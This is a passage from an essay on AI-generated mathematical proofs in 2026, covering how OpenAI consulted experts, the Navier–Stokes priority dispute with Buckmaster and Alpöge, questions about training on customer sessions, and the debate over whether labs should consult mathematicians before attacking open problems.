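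If Hermes is right, the computer scientists took no pay, signed no confidentiality agreements, and insisted that OpenAI publish all the raw data and fund a conference. They also warned that their involvement did not certify the proof. The same account dates the disproof to 16 October, which would mean that OpenAI recruited them and settled these terms within ten days.

The three groups' releases all differed, which suggests that OpenAI was willing to follow their advice. But somebody had to choose the shepherds, and OpenAI concedes that this affects who gets involved first and "creates asymmetry of information," as Pearl reports. The asymmetry was greatest in physics, where Gross's group could study the model's work while other specialists had to wait. According to Hermes, AGMAI had advised labs just before the release not to give chosen experts early access, partly because a lab would be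 using their reputations.

A reasonable argument for holding back the physics result is that private review gives a group time to write a readable account, and Gross's group accepted the Yang–Mills part of the work in November. Publishing everything at once is fairer to people outside the group, who can start work the same day. A lab can get some of both benefits by giving experts a fixed period for review and announcing nothing until it ends. OpenAI announced the physics result while it was still private, so other physicists knew that a proof existed but could not read it.

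### Explaining the result afterwards

By this stage consultation can no longer affect the release, but far more people can take part. After OpenAI's larger release earlier in October, mathematicians advising the company called it "the beginning, not the completion," Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release*. The company now describes its manuscripts as raw research data that other people must turn into scientific understanding.

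The Exponential Time Hypothesis gives an idea of how much work that can involve. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause has at most three variables. A formula with *n* variables has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible choices. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that, for some fixed number *s* above zero, every method, however clever, needs at least 2<sup>*sn*</sup> steps on the hardest formulas. OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly 2 to the power of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*) steps. As *n* grows, that exponent becomes smaller than *sn* for any fixed *s* above zero, so the hypothesis is false.

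Hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to argue that other problems have no fast solution. Researchers now have to decide which of those conclusions they can rescue. Fedor Fomin of the University of Bergen said several areas of the subject would need a complete revision and his own textbook would become obsolete, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). Clément Canonne of the University of Sydney said a whole web of results had collapsed and "we have no idea why yet."

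Impagliazzo and Paturi, who posed the problem, are in the group examining the disproof, and few people are better qualified to explain its consequences. But OpenAI went to them after it had an answer, when it was too late for them to say whether or how they wanted anyone to attack the problem.

Part of the group's job is to compare the manuscript with the formal proof. Popular AI notes that the Lean version establishes a slightly slower running time, with the log log *n* squared. That is still fast enough to disprove the hypothesis, but the formal proof does not cover the manuscript's sharper estimate. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that the experts had not given their verdict by 7 November and that Anthropic also has a disproof.

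An AI-written proof is harder to explain than a colleague's in one respect, because a reader who gets stuck on a human's paper can write to the author and ask where the idea came from. Yuen spent about an hour asking ChatGPT such questions and found the answers frustrating, partly because they mixed the vocabularies of several fields. OpenAI had published an account of the model's reasoning, but he found it "interesting but opaque," with a leap at the point he most wanted to understand. He thought he could check the calculations in an afternoon, but he did not know how long it would take to see why anyone would have tried that approach or what else it might prove.

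People also need a reason to do this work, so OpenAI's position on credit matters. The company says it does not seek academic credit for discoveries by its internal models, and Hermes reports that OpenAI gave the Simons Foundation $5 million to support researchers who study AI-produced results. Money and a share of the credit could restore some of the incentive that Spielman and Bessis fear is disappearing, though hiring committees will also have to value the work.

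### Who was asked, and when

The table sets each case against the five stages. A dash means that nobody has reported any consultation at that stage.

| Case | Choosing | Working | Checking | Planning the release | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gluon amplitudes, February 2026 | Strominger | Strominger, Skinner, Guevara | The same physicists, for a week | As authors of the preprint | As authors of the preprint |
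| Unit distance, May 2026 | — | — | Gowers, Litt, Sawin and others | — | Nine authors of a companion paper |
| Quantum parallel repetition, August 2026 | — | — | — | Yuen and a couple of others, days before | — |
| The three results of 26 October 2026 | — | — | — | Shepherds | Groups led by the shepherds |
| Cohen–Lenstra, December 2026 | — | Pagano | — | — | — |

Only the gluon row has an entry in the first column. In that case, OpenAI invited a physicist to visit, and he brought a problem that he wanted solved. No one has reported, for any of the five cases, that a lab chose a problem itself and then consulted the specialists before running its model.

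These five cases were chosen to illustrate different stages, so they can't show how often labs consult experts before attempting a problem, and some consultation may have stayed private. Early consultation is probably uncommon, though, given the scale of recent work. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the release of 6 October, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Strominger's visit dealt with one problem.

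## Rumours, confidences and races: the Navier–Stokes dispute

In early September 2026, OpenAI heard a rumor about someone else's unpublished mathematics and set its newest model to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. A week later it announced a solution, and two mathematicians who had used OpenAI's products for related research were asking how the company had found it.

### The problem and what OpenAI proved

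The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0.

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The second equation means each piece of fluid keeps the same volume as it moves. Friction tends to smooth the motion out. The question is whether the speed of a flow that starts smooth can still grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup.

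The Clay Institute's official description lists four statements, and a proof of any one would settle the prize problem. Statements A and B are that a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in unlimited space for A and in a repeating box for B. Statements C and D are that some flow breaks down in each of these settings, with a smooth outside force allowed. OpenAI proved C and D. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inward and stretches "like spaghetti." The central region shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite.

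The force must stay smooth, which is hard to achieve. Anyone can write down a velocity that becomes infinite, put it into the equation and call whatever is left over *f*, but that force will normally become infinite too. Acceleration, pressure and friction must all grow without limit while cancelling so precisely that the remainder stays smooth.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had worked on this approach for years while most specialists preferred computer simulations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation. They build a flow in layers, each finer than the last. In Tao's (2026) description, the coarser motion amplifies a small, rapid ripple exponentially until the ripple becomes dominant, just in time to amplify the next one. By 2023 they had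 used the method to produce blowup in a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The force in each layer was smooth, but the sum of the infinitely many forces was not, so the result would not meet the Clay Institute's requirements for Navier–Stokes.

### From 15 August to 8 September

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic spent about a year trying to make that force smooth. Buckmaster describes the project as a personal collaboration in which neither employer was officially involved. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which Willison notes they ran mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations. By 22 August they had checked the proof in Lean. Buckmaster called the first AI-written version the "most horrendous"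 proof he had ever read, and the two began rewriting it so that a person could follow it.

OpenAI says it heard on 1 September that two Millennium Problems had been solved. It set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium Problems and some easier questions, with separate groups for each of the four Navier–Stokes statements. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium Problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution.

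Staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and gave them to the other groups. Metz reports in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* that the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared this to a bumblebee cross-pollinating. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first launch, a group of around 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check it.

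Buckmaster had meanwhile heard a version of the rumor from a colleague and written to OpenAI himself. On 3 September he told a mathematician there that the rumor was probably about him, that he and Alpöge would soon post some results, and that the work was theirs and not Anthropic's. He did not name the problem. By his account, the mathematician replied that day that details would help the two sides avoid competing, and offered him computing power. Buckmaster suggested talking the following week.

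On Sunday 6 September, OpenAI asked to talk that day, and Buckmaster had two calls with the mathematician and with Sébastien Bubeck, who also does mathematics at OpenAI. Alpöge did not take part. OpenAI says it believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too, and offered to release the results together and recognize the pair's priority. Buckmaster says he received two proposals, both of which he declined. Under the first, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes the next day. Under the second, Buckmaster would write the Navier–Stokes paper alone and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had found the proof.

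The calls went badly. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Buckmaster alleges that when he threatened to make the exchanges public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" Gizmodo reports that Bubeck later apologized for an "extremely poor choice of words" and said he had been trying to convey the opposite.

Buckmaster and Alpöge released three results just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its own about 12 hours later. Tao called the pair's work "a remarkable achievement" and regretted that they had been forced to publish far earlier than planned. Buckmaster apologized for one of the papers, which he said could only be described as "AI slop".

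### The rumor

Buckmaster's first complaint is that OpenAI raced to the result after hearing about the pair's progress. OpenAI concedes much of this. According to Axios, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people at the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and "were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI also gives a second reason: its new model had just made a large jump in performance. The two sides still dispute how much the rumour contained and when OpenAI learned whose work it was about.

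The rumour, as OpenAI reports it, was false, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved any Millennium Problem. They had the forced Euler result and an unverified proof for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction. But a company can use even a false rumour to decide where to spend its money. Willison compares this to computer security, where hearing that a program has an unpatched flaw can be enough for someone to set AI agents to look for it.

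Altman described "rumors on the internet." The mathematical physicist Peter Woit looked for them and found none from 1 September; the earliest he could find was from 4 September. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) repeats hearsay that Alpöge told colleagues at Anthropic he was close to a solution and that the news reached OpenAI, perhaps with some information about the method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work until it was public.

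Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard the word "forced." He knew of hardly anyone else trying to solve the problem with a smooth force, and he did not think a model would turn to that approach within days of seeing the problem. But there is an innocent explanation. The official description includes statements C and D, OpenAI says it assigned all four statements, and its agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

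Comparing the proofs doesn't settle whether there was a leak. OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, but Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method, though its Euler proof did not. *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (Laín-Sanclemente, 2026) lists OpenAI, Alpöge and Buckmaster among those who have used the layered method that Laín-Sanclemente studies with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Two teams that started from the same published papers could easily arrive at similar proofs, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a leak.

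The dates are more awkward for OpenAI. Its Euler run took about 50 hours and began no earlier than 1 September, so the company cannot have decided to focus on Navier–Stokes before 3 September, the day Buckmaster sent his email. Neither side says whether the people running the agents knew about the email. If they did, they knew before the proof was finished that the rumor concerned two mathematicians who were about to publish. OpenAI can fairly answer that its mathematician asked for details and Buckmaster put off the conversation.

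Researchers call it scooping when someone publishes a result before another person known to be working on it. It was a problem long before AI. In a comment on Woit's post, the computer scientist Peter Shor recalls someone who mentioned a problem and their general approach to a researcher at another university, who soon posted a similar result. The victim had little chance of setting the record straight.

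Nobody can reserve a famous prize problem, so OpenAI broke no rule by attempting one. But few human rivals could have spent as much in response to a rumor. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. Willison estimates that the output for all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which implies about $6.5 million for the Navier–Stokes share.

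Another commenter on Woit's post turns the complaint on Buckmaster, arguing that he should have tried to work with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead of "outgunning them" with language models. This criticism has some merit. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu say in one of the three papers released on 7 September that they aim to extend the Madrid pair's theorem. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it "would have been nice to do this ourselves," although he was very happy for Buckmaster. The difference is that Buckmaster and Alpöge built on published work and credited its authors generously. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

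### The private sessions

The second complaint is about what OpenAI's customers type into its products. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. During the calls he asked whether the new model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. He was told that the model did not look up user data, and when he asked again about training, he got no answer. He says he does not know whether OpenAI used their data and that he is not accusing anyone.

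Private work could reach a model in two ways. An employee or an agent could read a customer's session, or the company could use the session to train a later model. OpenAI has denied the first outright. On 8 September it called the second unlikely, but said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

De-identifying a conversation means removing details that would show whose it was. This protects a patient who asks about a disease, but it does much less for a mathematician who wants to protect an idea. If a session contains a new way to control a fluid's layers, removing the mathematician's name leaves the method in the text and makes it harder to credit the person who thought of it.

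The next evening, OpenAI gave The New York Times a stronger answer. It said "categorically" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Two months reaches back to about 9 July, so the denial covers the most important period, from the breakthrough of 15 August onwards. If the denial is true, the model cannot have learned the finished Euler proof from Buckmaster's prompts.

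The denial does not cover the rest of the year. During those earlier months the pair were improving preliminary results, including one on fluid flow through porous material, where they also made the force smooth. The denial also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, and Alpöge may have had sessions of his own. So the two statements are consistent, and they leave open the smaller possibility that earlier drafts made some later model slightly better at this kind of argument.

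The Euler proofs are some evidence against even that. One might expect a model that had absorbed the pair's approach to reproduce blowup with a force, but OpenAI's agents found blowup without one. A subtler influence is still possible, and nobody could detect it by reading the proof. To settle the question, an outsider would need to know which of the pair's accounts allowed training, which sessions OpenAI kept, and which of those sessions went into the model, and OpenAI holds most of that information.

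According to Axios, the company says it does not train on what enterprise customers enter unless they agree, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. Buckmaster paid for his tools from his research funds, but it is not clear from this which kind of account he had. Willison complains that labs never explain what it means to use somebody's data "to improve model performance." He wants to know how likely his own work on a problem is to help a later model solve it for someone else before he does.

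Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, cites a LinkedIn post about a similar allegation. According to the post, the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun suspect OpenAI of training a model on their ChatGPT conversations. They had discussed whether every group, in the algebraic sense, can be approximated by shuffles of finite sets. One of OpenAI's ten results of 1 August was a group that can't be approximated this way. Torres treats the two disputes as a pattern and gives no reply from OpenAI. But neither suspicion has been confirmed, and this one has come through several people, so they don't establish a pattern.

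### The missing coauthor

Buckmaster's third complaint is that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author, and called it annoying that Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Scientific American reports that OpenAI has denied the allegations in general. In its post, OpenAI mentions the offer of a joint announcement but not who would have authored what. Quanta Magazine described the exchanges as murky, with each party giving its own version.

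On Buckmaster's account, the proposal was odd even before anyone mentioned Anthropic. OpenAI was offering him a paper to write on a Navier–Stokes proof that he had not seen and that neither he nor Alpöge had produced, so neither had earned authorship in the usual way. The offer may have been in recognition of how close he had come to the problem, but Alpöge had come just as close through their joint work. If OpenAI offered the paper only to Buckmaster, the obvious explanation is that he and Alpöge had different employers.

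A company may reasonably refuse to let a competitor's employee study an unreleased model. That would have been a reason to keep Alpöge away from the prompts and transcripts, but omitting his name from an account of the mathematics would have protected no secret. Buckmaster avoided the problem by refusing, and OpenAI's announcement named both men and recognized their priority on forced Euler. The complaint is therefore about something OpenAI allegedly tried to do, and the public accounts of it come from people involved in the dispute.

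### Later results

The Fields medallists published their declaration three days after OpenAI's announcement, while other mathematicians worked on the proofs. On 27 November Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University posted a simplified version of the Navier–Stokes argument, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), which still runs to more than 110 pages. They explain that OpenAI combined rapid pulses with a vortex that becomes singular, and that the pulses turn the badly behaved part of the required force into a smooth one. In Lei and Ren's version, if blowup happens at time 1, the top speed grows at least as fast as a constant times (1 − *t*)<sup>−(1+*δ*)/2</sup>, where *δ* is a positive number below 1/200.

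By 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge had gone further, proving blowup for Navier–Stokes with no outside force and checking the proof in Lean. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says they used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact one lies nearby. This was one of the routes specialists had expected to work. The speed grows as (1 − *t*)<sup>−1/2</sup>, the rate suggested by the equations' scaling, so this is a different kind of blowup from OpenAI's. The result is also stronger, because a force of zero is smooth, and a blowup without any force would have settled the prize question by itself.

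| Blowup result | Who announced it first | When |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, with a smooth force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | 7 September 2026 |
| Euler, with no force | OpenAI | 8 September 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes, with a smooth force | OpenAI | 8 September 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes, with no force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | By 20 November 2026 |

The pair and Matei Coiculescu have also written a readable proof of the unforced Euler result, which OpenAI had announced first. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so the Navier–Stokes problem officially remains unsolved.

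### When two discoveries are independent

Two people discover something independently when neither uses the other's unpublished work. By custom, both can then deserve credit, even if one published first. Independent discovery also used to be useful evidence that the idea was a natural one and that the two people hadn't made the same mistake.

OpenAI decided to try the Navier–Stokes problem because of a rumor about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says that its proof did not depend on them, and nothing public contradicts this. A historian could credit OpenAI with an independent proof and still say that it would not have looked for one that week without the pair.

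The two teams that took up the unclonable encryption question after the Simons Institute talk worked separately but used the same model. Ragavan sent his proof to his friend Yao-Ting Lin, a doctoral student of Ananth's in Santa Barbara. At the time, Lin was meeting with Ananth, who was telling him about his own proof with Sahai. Neither paper was public, and Lin put the researchers in touch.

Neither team copied the other, but both papers credit GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas, according to Scientific American. If the model produced the same idea for anyone who asked the right question, the papers may agree because they share a source. Each team can take credit for choosing the problem, directing the model and checking the proof. It is harder to say that either had the idea first, and the few hours between their submissions are a poor basis for dividing the credit.

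Just before posting, Ananth remembered seeing the model's first proposed scheme somewhere. Broadbent and several collaborators had published essentially the same construction earlier that year, and the new work was to prove that it gave the stronger security people wanted. "You kind of feel like you gave it on a silver platter," Broadbent said. Two teams can work independently of each other and still both rely, through the model, on a third team's work.

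On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about how hard it is to calculate with formulas. It concerns two numbers computed from a square grid. For a two-by-two grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids both are sums of many such products, and they differ only in that the determinant has minus signs, which allow shortcuts in calculating it. The labs proved that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Aaronson records in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs came with Lean versions.

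Each lab used its own model here, so the proofs are more plausibly independent than the two encryption papers, although both models had presumably learned from much the same published mathematics. The labs may have finished at about the same time by chance, or one may have heard that the other was close. OpenAI may also have had a finished proof for weeks and released it once Anthropic's came out. The shared release date alone doesn't show which of these happened, and each would affect credit differently.

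Dates of completion would help. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow has observed that a Lean proof now works as a timestamp in disputes over priority, Torres reports. A lab could go further and publish a digital fingerprint of its file, a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the contents but that nobody could produce without having the file. *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* (2026) uses such a fingerprint to identify the exact copy of OpenAI's Euler manuscript that it works from. A fingerprint can show that someone had a proof by a certain day, but not whether they were racing.

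### What a question gives away

A confidence is information shared on the understanding that the listener will not use it or pass it on. Mathematicians rely on confidences constantly, usually without spelling out the terms. People who consult a specialist about an unsolved problem need them too, because asking reveals their interest in the problem, and a detailed question about one step can reveal how far they have got.

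Buckmaster faced this difficulty on 3 September. To keep OpenAI from competing with him, he would have had to say what he was working on. OpenAI could then have kept the confidence and turned its agents to something else, but if it had not, he would have replaced a vague and mistaken rumor with his own accurate description. He told OpenAI only that results were coming, which protected his method but gave it no particular problem to avoid.

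Three days later OpenAI told Buckmaster that it had a proof, which made the pair hurry. A mathematician who met them afterwards wrote on Woit's blog that they had not slept that Sunday night because they were so intent on finishing the papers. OpenAI was right to tell them, since they would otherwise have learned about the proof from the news. But consulting them so late, without an agreed publication date, gave them a reason to rush out work they were not ready to show.

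Alpöge's job made it even harder to consult him in confidence. He worked at Anthropic, so by asking him a question OpenAI would have revealed to an Anthropic employee what its unreleased model was attempting. Many people who understand an important problem now work for an AI company, advise one or have colleagues who do. Even an academic with no such ties might be tempted to give the problem to a public model that evening.

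A lab can reveal less by asking early and broadly. Before 1 September, OpenAI could have asked specialists whether anyone was close to solving any of the six open Millennium Problems, revealing only that it had a strong new model. It could also have promised, before hearing any details, to leave a problem alone for a fixed time if somebody was about to publish. Buckmaster could have answered such an offer more freely than a request for details. But the promise would have bound only OpenAI, and another company that heard the same rumor could still have started its agents.

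## Should labs ask first? The argument and the objections

OpenAI could have asked specialists about the Millennium Problems before it started its agents. It is harder to say whether it owed them the question. Mathematicians have not agreed on one argument that it did, but several statements they published in September 2026 fit together into this one:

1. Open problems are valuable for the methods and the researchers that work on them produces, as well as for their answers.
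2. An unexplained answer from an internal model destroys part of that value.
3. The people working on a problem know best what would be lost.
4. So a lab should ask them before it attempts the problem, or hold back.

The first two premises come mainly from the Fields medallists' declaration, which Tao signed and posted on 11 September. Premise 3 is mostly implicit, though AGMAI comes close to stating it by insisting that mathematicians, not labs, direct the work of understanding AI results. AGMAI also goes further than the conclusion. It opened its recommendations of 29 September by asking labs to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models", meaning models that other scientists cannot use. The medallists write that the outcome will largely depend on the people who control the technology, but they propose no rule and do not ask for consultation or a veto.

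### What work on a problem produces

The medallists call students and ideas the most precious resources of their profession. They say they often suggest a problem mainly for the skills a student will develop by working on it. Martínez-Zoroa's dissertation, for example, made him one of the few people who could take the layered method further, although it did not solve the Navier–Stokes problem. A month before the declaration, Collas (2026) made the point more strongly in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calling human understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems and proofs its "residue".

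Many mathematicians agreed. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, reports nearly 8,000 endorsements by 22 September. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports that another group launched an Association for Human Mathematics in the week of the declaration, and that it had begun work on the association before the Navier–Stokes announcement. He also notes that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier.

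Gowers accepts that people learn from problems they fail to solve. But he objects to the medallists' claim that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, because he doesn't want to tell mathematicians who care most about solutions, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. He discloses that OpenAI gives him free access to its Pro models and has sometimes let him try a model a few days before release, but has never paid him.

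This disagreement does little to weaken premise 1, which requires only that work on a problem produces something valuable besides the answer. Gowers agrees that it does. But someone who shares his temperament may gladly give up some of those benefits to get the answer sooner, so a lab cannot assume that every specialist it asks will want it to wait.

In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) doubts that people will miss the by-products for long. He remembers going to a library for one book and finding a more interesting one beside it. Libraries worried about losing such chance finds when readers moved online, and some offered a "look around" feature, but people got used to doing without. The comparison is imperfect, because a reader who finds the right article online still has what they wanted, while a mathematician who wanted understanding and got only an answer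 does not. Gans still raises the fair question of whether mathematicians could get the same benefits in some other way.

András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, argues against reserving problems for people. His post *AI and Mathematics* (2026) appeared on Proofs and Prompts, a blog where mathematicians discuss AI. In it, he asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure in a few weeks with AI, but who insist that the understanding they gain from running experiments matters more. He argues that if solving a mathematical problem has value for the public, keeping AI away from it withholds that value, and if it has none, it is hard to explain why anyone should fund the work. Juhász thinks the problems are important, and points out that researchers have applied several branches of mathematics to detecting and treating cancer.

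The cancer analogy works because people die during the delay. But it is hard to name anyone who would have suffered if the average size of the 5-torsion subgroup had stayed unknown for another six months. Some mathematical results have urgent uses, and a lab that knew of one would have a good reason not to wait. The choice Juhász offers also leaves out a public benefit of unsolved problems, which is that working on them trains people in rare skills that some then take into other fields.

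He is right about permanent exclusion, however. Training can justify leaving a question open for a while, but it is difficult to see what the public would gain from never having a useful answer that is available. Premise 1 can therefore support reserving a problem for humans only temporarily.

### Tao's argument about scarce problems

Mathematicians lose more when a lab solves a problem if they can't find another one just as good, and Tao thinks good problems could become scarce. He grants that the supply of problems is infinite, since anyone can ask for some very distant digit of π, but says that the vast majority are not worth attention. Some are too easy or too far beyond known techniques to teach anyone anything, and others have no connection to other questions. He compares this to a country surrounded by ocean that still runs out of drinking water.

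According to Tao, AI also makes good problems harder to find, because it has flattened the differences in difficulty that used to guide researchers to them in many areas. Some problems remain too hard for AI, but the boundary is unclear because the technology keeps changing and the companies do not disclose their failures. He concludes that a promising problem is now the "scarce and precious resource", and that anyone who finds one has an incentive to keep it secret.

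Juhász expects new open problems to replace the solved ones, because most solved problems lead to deeper questions, and he thinks this will now happen faster. Tao's later remarks give this view some support. In *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from October, Tao (2026) says that most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computation, and that there is no limit to how hard problems can get. OpenAI's release that month is consistent with this, since most of the roughly 4,000 problems the company gave its model apparently remained unsolved.

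These two views are compatible if the shortage is of problems that people can recognize as worthwhile and have some hope of solving. People often find the next such problem by understanding the last solution. The unit-distance disproof, for example, probably created more good problems than it used up, because mathematicians soon understood it. Tao's worry is more plausible when hundreds of solutions arrive at once and hardly anyone has time to read them. Nobody has measured how quickly good problems appear and disappear, so the shortage is an expert's forecast. The forecast also depends on premise 2, because well-understood solutions help replace the problems they remove.

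### What an unexplained answer destroys

Two days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao wrote that AI tools can now solve the problem "but at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed". The medallists add that an idea from an AI model needs "willing mathematicians" to develop it fully and connect it with the rest of the subject. Humans can do similar harm by claiming a result without explaining it, as Bessis thinks he did with a theorem he had not written up.

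Some students have become discouraged. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, recalls that a student came to her office hours the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement to ask what the result meant, and said, "I really need some therapy." In late October another student told her that they used to be very motivated but no longer felt like making any effort, because the models could do everything from a prompt. Two conversations are weak evidence of a wider trend. The second student's complaint was about AI models in general, so neither a clearer proof nor a lab's decision to leave one problem alone would have helped much.

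Premise 2 therefore treats several kinds of harm as one. A good explanation is enough if nobody can follow a proof, and the lab can release the model that found it if outsiders lack access. Neither remedy helps someone who wanted to find the answer themselves.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the worry about understanding "will not age well." In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their minds about what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they have not digested. Nguyen expects that it may take "a village of mathematicians"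 to interpret an AI-written proof, and thinks this could be useful by making them decide what is worth understanding.

Amit Sahai, who used an OpenAI model on the unclonable encryption problem, is more impressed by the proofs. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), he says the systems he has worked with are "already producing beautiful new ideas" and do far more than carry out arguments a strong researcher would already understand. If he is right, an AI-written proof can give mathematicians new methods as well as an answer.

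Methods are easier to extract from some proofs than from others. People soon simplified the Landau–Siegel proof, but Yuen could not see where the crucial step in the quantum parallel repetition proof had come from. Nguyen's comparison with the classification of finite simple groups overlooks that a confused reader could write to one of the many people who spent decades on it. An AI-written proof may come with nobody who understands it, so the people who study it have to start from nothing, and they need a reason to take part.

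Academic credit could give them one. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes rewarding what he calls a "motivated explanation." He wants universities to give new and compelling explanations credit similar to what they have given for proofs of open problems. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and reached a similar view. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommend that the profession stop placing primary value on the first proof of a result, especially when an AI tool can produce one with little work. They also want it to value independent proofs and meaningful partial progress, even when AI-generated work overlaps with them. A researcher overtaken by a model could then still get credit for their work.

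In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that departments count papers and journals compete for results. He writes that it would be strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it so efficiently. He thinks 25 Fields medallists could have used their influence to demand new rewards, and wasted the chance.

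If the profession adopted these reforms, premise 2 would be much weaker. But hiring committees change slowly, and a student who graduates in 2027 will probably still face the old criteria. Until then, the premise is fairly convincing when a lab publishes a proof without explanation, but much less so when the lab writes a readable account of the proof and supports the people who study it.

### What the experts know

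The people working on a problem know things that a lab cannot learn from published papers, such as whether someone has almost finished a proof. But they also have a stake in what happens next. If a lab solves the problem, they may lose a project they have spent years on, and Juhász admits that mathematicians, himself included, fear for their jobs. They can also be wrong about the mathematics. Most specialists in the unit-distance problem had been trying to prove a conjecture that turned out to be false.

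The computational biologist Lior Pachter questions whether mathematicians nurture their students and ideas "with great care", as the medallists say they do. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, takes his counterexamples from mathematics connected with the Navier–Stokes equations:

- Juliusz Schauder taught high school because antisemitism kept him out of university posts. He later asked mathematicians abroad to help him escape the Nazis, many declined, and the Germans murdered him.
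- Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved in 1958 that the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations always have a unique solution. She was on the shortlist for the Fields Medal that year, but the committee chose two men.
- Karen Uhlenbeck, who in 2019 became the first woman to win the Abel Prize, was looking for work after her doctorate when she heard that "people did not hire women."

Pachter agrees with the medallists that AI companies do not aim at understanding. His complaint is that the mathematical community doesn't seem to either.

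A company is not entitled to make things worse even if mathematicians have treated their students badly. Pachter's history is a stronger objection to premise 3, because it casts doubt on who would count as an expert. A lab that wants to consult "the people working on a problem" will tend to write to professors with well-known papers. It would have missed Schauder at his high school, and today it might miss Wouter van Doorn, who works on Erdős problems outside academia. Premise 3 is a good reason to ask widely for information, but it gives labs little reason to let the people who reply decide what happens.

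### Whom to ask when hundreds of people care

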